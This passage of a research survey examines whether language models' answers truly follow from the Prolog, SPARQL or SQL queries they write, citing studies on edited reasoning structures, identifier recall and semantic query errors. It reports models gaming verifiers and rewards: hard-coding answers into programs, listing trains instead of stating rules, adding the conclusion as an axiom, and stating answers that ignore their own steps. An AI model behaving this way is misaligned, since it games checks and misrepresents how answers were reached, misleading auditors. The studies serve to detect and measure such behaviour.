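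The guarantee covers only the second stage, so it does not explain why the model chose one query over another. If a user asks who directed the films Ana wrote and adds, "I think she directed them herself," a model influenced by the remark might write the second query above, which returns Ana. The query would accurately record how the program got "Ana", but it would not mention the remark. It would still be more useful than a free-text explanation that hid the same influence, because a reader could see that the query looks up the writer instead of the director. A model might also work out an answer without showing its reasoning, then write a program that merely returns that answer. The output would still depend on the program, but the program would contain none of the reasoning.

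*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and calls its reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This broader sense of "faithful" includes keeping to the original problem. The narrower sense requires only that the result depend on the query, which it does even when the query is wrong, as the reversed query that returned Cal shows. A system can therefore meet the narrower guarantee in full while answering the wrong question every time.

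*Logic-LM* also has a third stage, in which either a fixed rule or a language model translates the solver's output into ordinary language. A fixed rule preserves the answer's dependence on the query, but a language model does so only if it reports the output accurately. How reliably models do this has to be tested by experiment.

### Editing the steps and watching the answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Breaking the Chain*. They studied systems in which a model first fills in a formal structure, such as a checklist or a query, and then answers. Such structures appeal to organisations that want an expert to be able to correct an entry and get a corrected answer. They chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the answer, so each edit leads to exactly one correct answer.

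They used four tasks:

| Task | What the model writes first | What it then answers | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A checklist of points in a student's chemistry answer | The grade | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | True-or-false answers to questions about a claim | Whether the evidence supports the claim | 178 |
| TabFact | A query over a table | Whether a statement about the table is true | 1,252 |
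| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | The program's output | 788 |

TabFact is the closest to answering questions over a knowledge graph. If a table had one row per film, with columns for the writer and the director, the statement "Ben directed two films" would become roughly this query:

```
eq{count{filter_eq{all_rows; director; ben}}; 2}
```

The query selects the rows with Ben as director, counts them, and compares the count with 2. The result is true on the film data. Changing `director` to `writer` makes it false, because Ben wrote nothing. In the main experiment, the model wrote the query and then stated the result itself, without any software running the query.

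In the experiment, the researchers replaced the model's structure with the correct one if it was wrong, and otherwise made a change that should alter the answer. They then placed the edited structure at the start of the model's reply, as though the model had written it, and had the model continue with only the answer. In one chemistry example, the model had marked seven points as true and given a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the points to false, the model correctly gave a 6.

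Somov and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. Let m be the structure the model wrote for an item, y the answer it gave, and C(m) the answer that software computes from m. After an edit, m* is the edited structure and y* is the model's new answer. N is the number of items, and 1(...) equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise.

```
F_ID     = (1/N) × Σ 1( C(m) = y )
F_Strong = (1/N) × Σ 1( C(m) = y  and  C(m*) = y* )
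```

F_ID is the share of items for which the model's original answer agreed with its own structure. A model could score well on this by working out the answer separately and reaching the same result. F_Strong also requires the new answer to agree with the edited structure, which is much less likely to happen by coincidence. The gap between the two is therefore the share of items where the answer seemed to depend on the structure but did not change to match the edit.

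The researchers tested 12 open models from four families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Averaged over all 12, the scores were:

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For AVeriTeC, the paper reports a fall from about 0.72 to 0.49, which matches the average without the largest model. Either way, models often kept their original verdict on a claim after its checklist had changed. They could also answer most of these questions without a checklist (0.82 accuracy on average), so they had another way to reach the verdict.

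TabFact's small gap is not reassuring, because both scores are so low. A model that guessed "true" or "false" at random would agree with a working query about half the time, so an F_ID of 0.29 suggests that many of the queries would not run. The largest model did much better, at 0.66 before the edits and 0.56 on the stricter measure. Even so, in nearly half of all cases, a reader could not rely on its answer following from its query.

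Models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that made a correct structure wrong than one that corrected a wrong structure. This is a problem for auditing, because the person checking the structure is usually trying to fix an error, and the model may not correct its answer when they do.

The gaps may arise because a model ignores the structure or because it uses it incorrectly, since running a query without a computer is hard. To remove the second possibility, Somov and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight models and gave each one a tool that computed the answer. The model only had to pass its structure to the tool, whose output counted as the answer. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were small models, including Gemma 2 2B, which still had a gap of 0.26 on the chemistry task because it had difficulty writing a valid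 tool call.

This strongly supports running queries with separate software, but it doesn't show that models had started to follow the structure. Once a tool supplies the answer, the model can't substitute its own, so the test measures only whether the model can copy an edited query accurately. A system that runs the query directly from the model's output doesn't even need the copying step.

Average accuracy on TabFact fell from 0.49 to 0.28 when a tool ran the queries. One model, Falcon 3 7B, judged 86% of the statements correctly with no query, 56% when it wrote a query and stated the result itself, and 20% when the tool ran its query. Presumably the model could often tell whether a statement was true but could not write a query that worked. With the tool, it could no longer ignore a bad query, which made the record more faithful but the answers less accurate. An auditor may still prefer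 the tool, since it shows when a query fails to run.

Telling models to obey the structure was much less effective than using a tool. The strongest instructions, which described the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", lowered Qwen 3 8B's F_Strong score on AVeriTeC from 0.31 to 0.21. Training the same model to follow edits raised its score on the chemistry task from 0.52 to 0.73, but its AVeriTeC score stayed at about 0.3 even as accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92.

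The models were open, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode in Qwen 3, the only family that had one. Today's best models can probably work out the result of a simple query far more reliably than these models could, but it is less clear that they would follow an edited query when they could already answer the question without it. On CRUXEval, where a model can work out a program's output directly from its code, the largest model had the highest F_ID of all (0.74) but an F_Strong of only 0.16.

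### When the model also states an answer

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example of a model whose answer doesn't match its written steps. They trained small models to solve word problems by writing a computational graph, which is a set of linked arithmetic steps that software can run, not a knowledge graph. In some experiments, the models also stated an answer after the graph, so the researchers could compare that answer with the result of running the steps.

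One set of problems came from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths questions that models may have seen in training. The researchers kept the questions but redefined the arithmetic signs in the prompt, so that "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". Qwen3-4B wrote steps that gave the correct new answer for 44.29% of the problems, but its stated answer was correct for only 0.20%. In 42.0% of cases, the stated answer matched the original GSM8K answer. The model had apparently written suitable steps for the new problem and then recalled the answer to the old one.

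Training can reduce this kind of mismatch. On two other sets of maths problems, it cut the average difference in accuracy between the steps and the stated answers to 0.4 percentage points or less. But none of the training in the study made the models follow edited steps on the altered GSM8K problems, where F_Strong was zero for all four models.

Something similar could happen with a knowledge graph whose owner has corrected a common error. The query would retrieve the corrected fact, while a model that stated its own answer might repeat the error from its training data. Senatorov and colleagues did not test this, but their result suggests that a correct query next to an answer is weak evidence that the answer came from the query, so the user needs to see the program's output.

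### Simulating Prolog

Some systems deliberately skip execution. Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) point out in *FLARE* that many questions do not fit strict logic, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", which depends on common sense and on what counts as tasting good. Programs also often fail to run. In the researchers' tests, Faithful Chain-of-Thought with Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on six of nine datasets, apparently because the model could not reliably produce working code in the required form.

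In FLARE, the model writes a plan, then a Prolog program containing both the facts and the query, and then an imitation of the record that Prolog would produce while searching for a solution. For the film question, the imitated search might try *Alder*, find Ben, go back for *Birch*, and find Ben again. The model then reads this imitation and gives an answer. No Prolog interpreter runs the program, so a faulty program need not stop the system, and the model can add common-sense judgements along the way.

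This flexibility improved accuracy. With GPT-3.5, FLARE scored 65.5% on a set of questions like the aloe vera one, compared with 51.5% for Faithful Chain-of-Thought. On a set of maths problems, it scored 82.1% compared with 75.8%. Arakelyan and colleagues report that running the programs gave the right answer only 47% of the time on average, so requiring execution would have lowered accuracy.

In FLARE, the model imitates the program's search in free text styled like Prolog, so it can include a fact that the program doesn't contain. To check for this, the researchers run the programs afterwards and measure how much of each real search record also appears in the model's version, which was possible for the 67% of programs that ran. Models with more overlap were also more accurate, but this doesn't show that their answers depend on the code. An imitation could match the real record line for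 line except for the last step, which might be the step that gives the answer. The researchers observe that a perfect match would amount to running the program. An auditor with FLARE's output can therefore look for discrepancies in about two-thirds of cases, which is more than ordinary free text allows, but can't be sure that the answer follows from the code.

### π-CoT and the last step

π-CoT, the method that Wan and colleagues propose, does use a real Prolog interpreter, but a language model works on either side of it. The method is for questions about ordinary documents, where no knowledge graph exists yet. First, the model turns the question into a Prolog query, such as the one for Ana's films. Software then takes the conditions one at a time. It would turn `written_by(F, ana)` into a question like "Which films did Ana write?", retrieve some passages of text, and have the model answer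 from them. The answers become Prolog facts, and the next condition starts from those. Once all the conditions have answers, Prolog runs the query over the facts it has collected.

In the last step, the model receives the original question, the passages, the facts reworded as notes, and Prolog's result. It reasons in free text and writes the final answer. If Prolog found a result, the prompt instructs the model to copy it.

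Wan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions from each of three datasets based on Wikipedia. They compared it with standard retrieval, which searches once and then answers, and with two methods that break the search into steps using free text. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
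|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 38.8 | 37.2 | 11.0 |
| Self-Ask | 19.2 | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| IRCoT | 40.4 | 32.4 | 17.6 |
| π-CoT | 42.0 | 49.4 | 15.2 |

π-CoT's lead over IRCoT on 2WikiMultiHopQA was large and statistically significant, but the two performed about equally well on the other two datasets. π-CoT had a clearer advantage on PhantomWiki, a collection of documents about fictional people that no model could have memorised. When all the documents fitted in the prompt, its F1 score on the smaller version was 91.4%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary free-text reasoning. On a version ten times as large, the scores were 56.9% and 41.7%. Prolog seems to help most when a question has many branches to keep track of.

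π-CoT guarantees only that Prolog's result follows from the query and the collected facts, and those facts are the model's reading of the passages. If the model misread a passage and recorded Ana as the writer of *Cedar*, Prolog would validly infer that Ana directed one of her own films. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a false fact can affect everything after it. The system keeps the passages, so a patient reader could trace such a mistake.

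The other loss is in the last step, where the model is instructed to copy the result instead of software printing it. The experiments in *Breaking the Chain* give some reason to doubt that models always follow such instructions, although copying a name is much easier than working out what a query returns. Prolog also found no result to copy for 27% of the HotpotQA questions, 20% of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and about 40% of those from MuSiQue. The model answers these questions by reasoning in free text over the notes and passages.

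Some of those answers are right, partly because a language model can match two spellings of a person's name, while Prolog treats them as different things. When the researchers gave the last step only the question and Prolog's result, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from the 42.0% in the table to 34.0%, a drop equal to nearly a fifth of π-CoT's correct answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell only from 49.4% to 47.8%.

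The harm a strict rule does therefore varies a great deal with the data, and a developer doesn't have to choose one rule for every question. Software could print Prolog's result whenever there is one and label all other answers as the model's own. The same precaution would suit SPARQL-LLM, which has a language model put the query's result into words. With the raw result beside the model's reply, a user who reads "Ben" could quickly check that the program returned `ben`.

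## Does the query contain the reasoning?

An answer can depend entirely on a query that explains nothing. Asked who directed the films Ana wrote, a model could write this in Prolog:

```
D = ben.
```

Prolog runs it and returns Ben, which is correct. The answer certainly depends on the query, but Prolog would return Ben over an empty graph too. Whatever led the model to Ben happened before it wrote the query, and an auditor has nothing to check. SPARQL allows the same trick, because `VALUES` sets a variable directly without looking at any triple:

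```
SELECT ?d WHERE { VALUES ?d { :ben } }
```

A query can also leave out reasoning in less obvious ways. A model could write its own facts, such as `written_by(elm, ana)` and `directed_by(elm, dee)`, and then run a valid query over them. Every step would be visible, but the data would have come from the model instead of the graph. Or the model could work out the hard part first and then query the real graph. The query `directed_by(alder, D)` looks up a director, but it doesn't show how the model got from Ana to *Alder*. Even the full query with two conditions leaves one choice unexplained, because `ana` stands for one particular Ana and the query doesn't show why the model picked her.

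### Answers written into programs

The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each problem, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each response contained reasoning in English, then a Prolog program whose `solve` clause returned the final number.

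The researchers compared four prompts:

- Base asks for brief reasoning and a program with a single clause.
- Struct asks for numbered steps, and for code that defines any constants and intermediate values it needs.
- Declare requires a named fact for every number in the problem, such as `bags_per_trip(james, 10)`, and a program that calculates from those facts.
- Reflect is Struct with an added instruction to review the reasoning before writing the program.

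They also compared three ways of rewarding the model. The simplest gave 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that ran without returning a number, plus smaller amounts for Prolog syntax and layout. The second added a reward for resembling a reference program. The third also rewarded structure, but cut the structure score to a fifth if `solve` simply assigned a number.

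One logged response, from the model trained with the Struct prompt and the simplest reward, shows what can go wrong. Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the remainder one day and a third of what is left the next. The model worked through all of this correctly in English and reached 10. Then it wrote:

```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog did no arithmetic at all. The steps that matter are in the free text, where nothing forces them to agree with the program.

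Mellgren and colleagues measured how common this was using structural validity, the share of programs with at least one predicate (a named relation) besides `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint in curly braces. The table compares results on 375 problems for the simplest reward and the one that included structure. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number, right or wrong.

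| Prompt | Accuracy, simplest reward | Accuracy, structure rewarded | Structural validity, simplest reward | Structural validity, structure rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.33% | 82.93% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Struct | 89.87% | 83.73% | 1.60% | 89.60% |
| Declare | 66.93% | 62.40% | 94.67% | 90.40% |
| Reflect | 88.53% | 87.73% | 1.33% | 91.47% |

In the paper's results table, Declare's structural validity rises from 49.60% with one attempt to 94.67% with up to 20, both under the simplest reward. The paper's text attributes this rise to rewarding structure, but with the number of attempts held equal, rewarding structure slightly lowered Declare's structural validity. The Declare prompt had already led the model to write structured programs, though it also greatly reduced accuracy.

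The reward had a very large effect with both Struct and Reflect, but the loss of accuracy varied. With Struct, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points when the model had 20 attempts and by 21 points when it had one (from 85.33% to 64.27%). With Reflect, it fell by 0.8 points with 20 attempts (three problems out of 375) and by 2.4 points with one. So a model can learn to put more of its reasoning into its programs without becoming much less accurate, at least on problems this easy, though the result depends heavily on the prompt.

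Mellgren and colleagues interpret the empty programs as reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. This fits the cake example, because the model was instructed under Struct to include intermediate calculations in the code and received full marks for correctness without them. It fits Base less well, because the Base prompt's template has the line `X = final numeric answer`, so a model that wrote only the number was following the prompt.

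Structural validity is also a crude measure. In another logged example, the model was asked how many of 36 pets were bunnies if 25% were dogs and 50% were cats. Its program contained the line `{X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}`, which includes the whole calculation but counts as invalid because the program defines no other predicate. A program with one unused fact and the line `{X = 10}` would count as valid, even though it only states an answer. A score of 1.60% or 90% therefore doesn't measure the share of programs that contain the reasoning.

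Larger and newer models take similar shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains as Prolog facts and asked for a rule that picked out the eastbound ones, such as having a red car. GPT-5-mini sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name. It took such shortcuts 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-5 once disguised its list as a rule by naming particular cars, which a hurried reader could easily miss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not had this type of reinforcement learning, never took these shortcuts. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model. One copy's reward checked only whether its rules labeled the trains correctly, and that copy developed the shortcut. The other copy's rules also had to work after software renamed all the trains and cars, and it did not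 develop the shortcut.

### When the facts are in a graph

A model that is good at sums can solve a maths problem before it writes any code, because the problem contains all the numbers it needs. The question about Ana's films doesn't include the facts needed to answer it, so a model querying a private graph it has never seen could only guess that `D = ben`. This is an advantage of keeping the facts outside the model, and the maths results therefore probably overstate the problem for knowledge graphs.

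The advantage is smaller when the graph is public and the model may have learned its contents in training. It is also smaller when the model can explore the data before it writes the final query. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies this second case with SQL. The agent could run queries on a shop's database, see the results, and then submit a final query for scoring. If it had already found that the answer was 12, it could submit a query that just returned 12.

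Rai and colleagues wrote 2,839 cheating queries to see which ones a reward would accept. A reward that compared results on a single database gave full marks to 54.1% of them, including every query that merely stated the answer. The researchers also ran each query on altered copies of the database that the agent could not see. Some copies had extra customers, for example, which changed the correct answer, so a query had to compute the answer from the data to pass. This test rejected all 1,302 stated answers and none of 2,847 correct queries.

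Queries that named particular rows were harder to catch, and 54 of 235 still passed because the altered copies had kept the same row numbers. The equivalent on the film graph is a query that looks up the directors of *Alder* and *Birch* by name instead of asking for films that Ana wrote. Its answer would change if *Alder* got a new director, but it would miss any film that Ana wrote next year.

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to cheat on, since a model can guess the answer without knowing anything. Rai and colleagues found that, on all 314 questions where "yes" was correct, the training toolkit AgentTune gave full reward to a query that always returned "yes". The toolkit's maintainers have since fixed this. Rai and colleagues wrote the cheating queries themselves, so the results show which queries a reward would accept, not how often models cheat. In their training runs, the reward with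 altered copies differed from the ordinary one on only about 5–7% of the agent's attempts.

The closest knowledge-graph counterpart to the Prolog study is more encouraging. In *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to query DBLP, a graph of scholarly publications. The prompt supplied the correct items and relations for each question, and the model wrote one query without seeing any data. Most of the reward came from returning the right results, but part depended on including every item and relation from the prompt, which a query that only stated an answer would have lost.

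The share of questions with exactly the right results rose from 7% to 47% overall, and to 93% on questions about a single fact. It seems unlikely that such a small model could have done that from memory, so most of its correct queries presumably retrieved their answers. Adding a reward for resembling the reference query lowered the overall figure slightly, to 44%. Ordinary training on reference queries did better than either, at 69%. However, the prompt already supplied the items and relations, so the model didn't have to make the difficult choice of which ones to use.

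### Facts that the model supplied

A SPARQL `SELECT` query can read a graph but cannot add triples to it. In systems such as FLARE, the model writes a whole Prolog program, so it can add facts in the same file as the query. Suppose a user asks for films set in Chile, and the graph records only that a film is set in Santiago. The model might add `located_in(santiago, chile)`. That fact is true and the answer may well be right, but the answer now depends partly on a fact that came from the model rather than the graph.

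Logic problems can show how often models do this, because each problem states every premise. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to solve 303 such problems in Lean, a language with software that checks proofs. The software confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms, the statements the proof may assume. It cannot check whether those axioms match the English premises.

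When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported that they could not find a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the researchers instead split the work into two stages and told the models to keep the axioms from the first stage while writing the proof in the second, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself, which is the same trick as `D = ben` inside a longer document. Another 17 were general knowledge, like the location of Santiago. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at an honest proof.

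Comparing the two stages easily exposes these additions. Similarly, software could list every fact in a Prolog program that is missing from the graph. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find. It rarely added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, so the two stages matched but were both wrong. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and then used that interpretation.

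Banning additions altogether can rule out conclusions that depend on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports tests on legal texts in which language models accepted conclusions that logic software, working from a formal version of the text, did not. In many cases the formal version lacked an assumption needed to connect the text to the conclusion. But when models wrote the formal version, they also added permissions and obligations with no basis in the text. Auditing depends most on a record that separates the model's assumptions from the stored facts, so that a reader can accept the location of Santiago and question the rest.

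### Identifiers recalled from memory

A query can draw all its facts from the graph and still depend on the model's memory for its identifiers, such as Q5950 for James Brown the musician.

*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment that measured how much this matters. The researchers gave 11 open models the same questions under three conditions. In one, the prompt contained just the question and an instruction to write a query for Wikidata. In another, it also listed the identifiers that the query needed, for example that Q40984 is Skype and P178 is "developer". For the third, the researchers replaced those identifiers with random numbers, such as `kg:6211` for Skype, and did not mention Wikidata. Afterwards, software changed the numbers back and ran the query. These are the results for Mistral-Large, the most accurate model on QALD-9-plus, a widely used set of questions:

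| Prompt | Questions | Valid queries | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 471 | 447 | 30 |
| Real identifiers | 460 | 450 | 279 |
| Masked identifiers | 460 | 426 | 212 |

When Mistral-Large wasn't given identifiers, it wrote valid SPARQL 95% of the time, but only 6% of its queries were correct because it usually got the identifiers wrong.

Masking the identifiers reduced the number of correct queries by about a quarter. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* interprets this kind of result as a sign that models rely on memorised data. Its strongest evidence is that queries for the masked graph contained real Wikidata codes that were not in the prompt, which the models had evidently recalled from Wikidata queries they had seen before. It reports a frequency of 0.32 for this error with Mistral-Large on QALD-9-plus.

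The drop from 279 to 212 is weaker evidence, because masking also removed any hint about how the graph arranges its facts. A person who knew Wikidata well but had memorised none of its codes might also do worse. The 212 correct queries are encouraging, since the model could build them from labels such as "Skype" and "developer" without recognising the identifiers. But the list of identifiers came from the reference queries, so in both conditions the researchers had already chosen the right relations for the model.

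On MCWQ, a less familiar set of questions with more conditions, the best model answered 24 of 155 correctly with real identifiers, and no model answered more than two correctly with masked ones. Some of that gap is due to the difficulty of the questions.

Models recall the codes of popular entities more easily. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (2025), Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues asked models for the Wikidata codes of 200 very common entities. GPT-4 got 74% of the 39 most popular right, but only 48% of the other 161. Llama-3-70B got 36% and 19%. On the 100 most common relations, GPT-4 scored about 80% regardless of popularity. These are all among the best-known items in Wikidata, so recall is likely to be much worse for an obscure screenwriter called Ana. Current models may remember more codes, but Wikidata will always contain many that they have rarely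 or never seen.

A recalled identifier is still much more useful to an auditor than a recalled answer, because anyone can look up Q5950 and see that it is the musician, whereas `D = ben` gives them nothing to look up. But the query does not show the alternatives that the model passed over.

### Looking up identifiers after writing the query

Instead of trusting the model's memory, a system can have it write names and leave the codes to other software. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, call their version PGMR. The model writes a query with placeholders, then gives a label and short description for each one. For the film question, the output would look roughly like this:

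```
SELECT DISTINCT ?d WHERE { ?f relation1 entity1 . ?f relation2 ?d . }

entity1   = Ana: screenwriter
relation1 = written by: person who wrote the film's script
relation2 = directed by: person who directed the film
```

Software then searches a stored list for an item with the same label. If it finds none, or more than one, it picks the item whose label and description are closest in meaning to the model's. Finally, it puts the codes into the query.

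Sharma and colleagues compared this with having the model write the codes unaided, and with searching for likely codes first and adding them to the prompt. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of Wikidata questions. An invented code here is one that is not in the stored list.

| Method | LC-QuAD 2.0: queries with an invented code | LC-QuAD 2.0: queries with all the right entities | QALD-10: queries with an invented code | QALD-10: queries with all the right entities |
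|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89.84% | 1.52% | 89.09% | 1.27% |
| Search before writing | 7.23% | 90.19% | 8.12% | 60.15% |
| PGMR | 0.0% | 94.26% | 0.0% | 53.55% |

The zeros follow from the design, because software that chooses from a list cannot return a code that isn't on it, though it can choose the wrong one. On QALD-10, which has harder questions and little training data, PGMR had the right entities in only 54% of its queries, fewer than the system that searched first. PGMR's answers were still slightly better, with an F1 score of 39.41 against 35.46.

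This changes which mistakes an auditor has to look for. A query with an invented code will often return nothing, which at least alerts the user, but one with a real code for the wrong person may return a believable answer.

PGMR can also refuse to answer if no item on the list is similar enough to the description. When the researchers deleted some entities from the list, a stricter similarity threshold produced more correct refusals but fewer correct queries on the questions the system could still answer. The list was small because it held only identifiers from the test datasets. Making it nine times larger with irrelevant entities lowered the share of correct queries by only about 4%, though the larger list was still far smaller than all of Wikidata.

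The labels and descriptions may be more useful for auditing than the improvement in accuracy, if the system keeps them. If a user asks where James Brown was born and the model writes "James Brown: American singer", a user who meant the quarterback can see the misunderstanding without looking up a code. If the description is right but the software picked the biologist, the reader can find the error by comparing the description with the item. The model still supplied the word "singer", since the question contained only a name.

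## Does the query ask what the user asked?

A query can retrieve every fact from the graph, show every step, and still answer a question that nobody asked. Four properties are easy to confuse:

1. The query parses, which means that it follows the grammar of the query language.
2. It runs, which means that a program can execute it without an error.
3. It returns the expected answer on the data at hand.
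4. It means what the question means.

Only the fourth concerns whether the query matches the user's question. Software can test the first two without help, and the third if somebody supplies the expected answer. No execution engine can test the fourth, because it receives only the query. If the user asked who directed a film and the query contains `written_by`, nothing in Prolog's input shows the error.

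Models can write far more queries that run than queries that return the right results. *CypherBench* (2024) tested models on writing queries in Cypher, another graph query language, for seven graphs on subjects such as films and politics. Of the queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, 96.34% ran, but only 61.58% returned the same results as the reference query. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* reports a far wider gap for models that had to recall Wikidata's identifiers. These models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of every kind, but errors of meaning still outnumber errors of grammar. In a 2026 test on questions about scientific research, *GGC* counts 42 errors of meaning among 56 failures.

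A query can also have the right meaning but fail the comparison with the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to zero on CypherBench questions that asked for a sorted list. It usually found the right items but added a column with the values it had sorted them by. Few users would mind the extra column, but it kept the results from matching the reference.

### The right answer from the wrong query

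Take the question "Who directed the films Ana wrote after 2010?" and assume for now that "after 2010" refers to the release year. The first query below is correct, but the second leaves out the year.

```
written_by(F, ana), release_year(F, Y), Y > 2010, directed_by(F, D).
written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D).
```

The first query finds *Alder*, from 2012, and returns Ben. The second finds *Alder* and *Birch* and also returns Ben, who directed both. The second query is spurious, meaning it misstates the question but returns the right answer on this data. It returns Ben twice, but many benchmarks ignore duplicates and would give it full credit for execution accuracy. A user who already knew that the answer was Ben would have no reason to look further.

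If Dee had directed *Birch*, the first query would still return Ben, but the second would return Ben and Dee. The error didn't show in the original graph because the missing condition made no difference to the answer. The condition matters only if one of Ana's older films has a director who made none of her newer ones.

Testing on several versions of the graph helps because different versions expose different errors. Suppose a third query used `Y >= 2010`, which wrongly includes 2010. It would return Ben on both versions of the graph, because none of Ana's films came out that year. To catch this mistake, a tester would need to add a 2010 film of Ana's with a different director.

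Two queries are equivalent if they return the same results on every possible database. No program can decide this for every pair of SQL queries, so researchers compare the queries' results on a limited number of databases instead. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) describes an early version of this method, which used 30 altered tables per question to remove spurious queries from a parser's training data. Crowdworkers answered the questions using altered tables, and in 11.3% of cases their answers ruled out every candidate query. Some workers had made mistakes, some altered data made no sense (such as a person who died before being born), and some questions seemed to mean something different once the data changed. In the other cases, the method removed 92.1% of the spurious queries.

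With a reference query, people don't have to write new answers for each altered database, because software can run the query to get them. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used reference queries to measure how often testing on a single database misses a wrong query. They took the reference queries from Spider, a widely used SQL benchmark, and made an average of 94 altered copies of each. Each copy had one change, such as a different number, a different column or a missing condition. On a single database, 5% of the copies returned the same results as the original. With 1,000 random databases, less than 1% did, and some of those copies were equivalent to the original. Because software made the changes, the 5% does not measure how often language models write spurious queries.

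### Kinds of error

Most errors of meaning fall into a few groups. The table shows what happens when each kind of error is introduced into the correct query above and the query is run on the original nine facts. The last row uses a different question, "How many people directed films that Ana wrote?"

| Error | Change to the query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | `written_by(F, D)` in place of `directed_by(F, D)` | Ana |
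| Reversed direction | `written_by(ana, F)` in place of `written_by(F, ana)` | Nothing |
| Dropped condition | `Y > 2010` left out | Ben |
| Added condition | `Y < 2015` included | Ben |
| Wrong entity | `cal` in place of `ana` | Ana |
| Wrong counting or grouping | Counts films instead of people | 2 instead of 1 |

Only the reversed query produces an obviously wrong answer, because films and people are different kinds of thing. When a relation connects two things of the same kind, the reversed query may return a believable answer. When language models reworded questions for CypherBench, a common mistake was to confuse "companies that are subsidiaries" with "companies that have subsidiaries", and many graphs would have answers to both.

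Queries that drop a condition often drop the one specifying what kind of thing the user wants. *Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) has a separate error category for queries that omit Wikidata's "instance of" relation where they need it. The same type of omission led a DBpedia query for the most populous country to return an Indian village. Counting errors can depend on how a graph handles names. On one simple type of question in CypherBench, most errors came from models merging different items that shared a name, as if two screenwriters called Ana were one person.

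The mix of errors varies between benchmarks. *SAGA* (2026) sorts 111 wrong answers from SPINACH, a system that queries Wikidata:

| Error | QALD-7 | QALD-9-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Relation unsuited to the kind of item | 18 | 23 |
| Wrong entity | 2 | 35 |
| Wrong structure | 8 | 25 |

The first row covers errors such as applying a relation meant for species to a person, but not using `written_by` in place of `directed_by`, because both of those relations connect films to people. Software that knows which relations suit which items can flag the first error but not the second. Many of the wrong queries in CypherBench's sample were of the second kind, fitting the graph's schema but not the question.

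### Questions with more than one reading

The film question is ambiguous in a way that no correction to the query can fix. *Alder* came out in 2012, but Ana may have written it in 2009. The graph records only release years, so using them in the query is sensible, but a user interested in Ana's career may have meant the year she wrote each script. Both readings are defensible, so neither belongs in the table of errors.

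*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) lists six plausible SQL queries for the question "What ages do people have?" The queries differ in whether they repeat ages, include missing values or count the people of each age. If two people tie for oldest, a system asked "What is the first name of the oldest person?" could return both names, pick one, or point out that the question wrongly assumes there is only one oldest person.

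Renggli and colleagues divide evaluation errors into two types. In a false positive, a benchmark accepts a wrong query, usually because the query returns the right results by chance. In a false negative, a benchmark rejects a good query, often because it has only one reference query for a question with several readings. Reducing one type can increase the other. For example, a benchmark that ignores duplicates will accept more readings of the question about ages, but also a query that wrongly lists the same age many times. The researchers based these categories on failures they inspected by hand, and do not estimate how common each one is.

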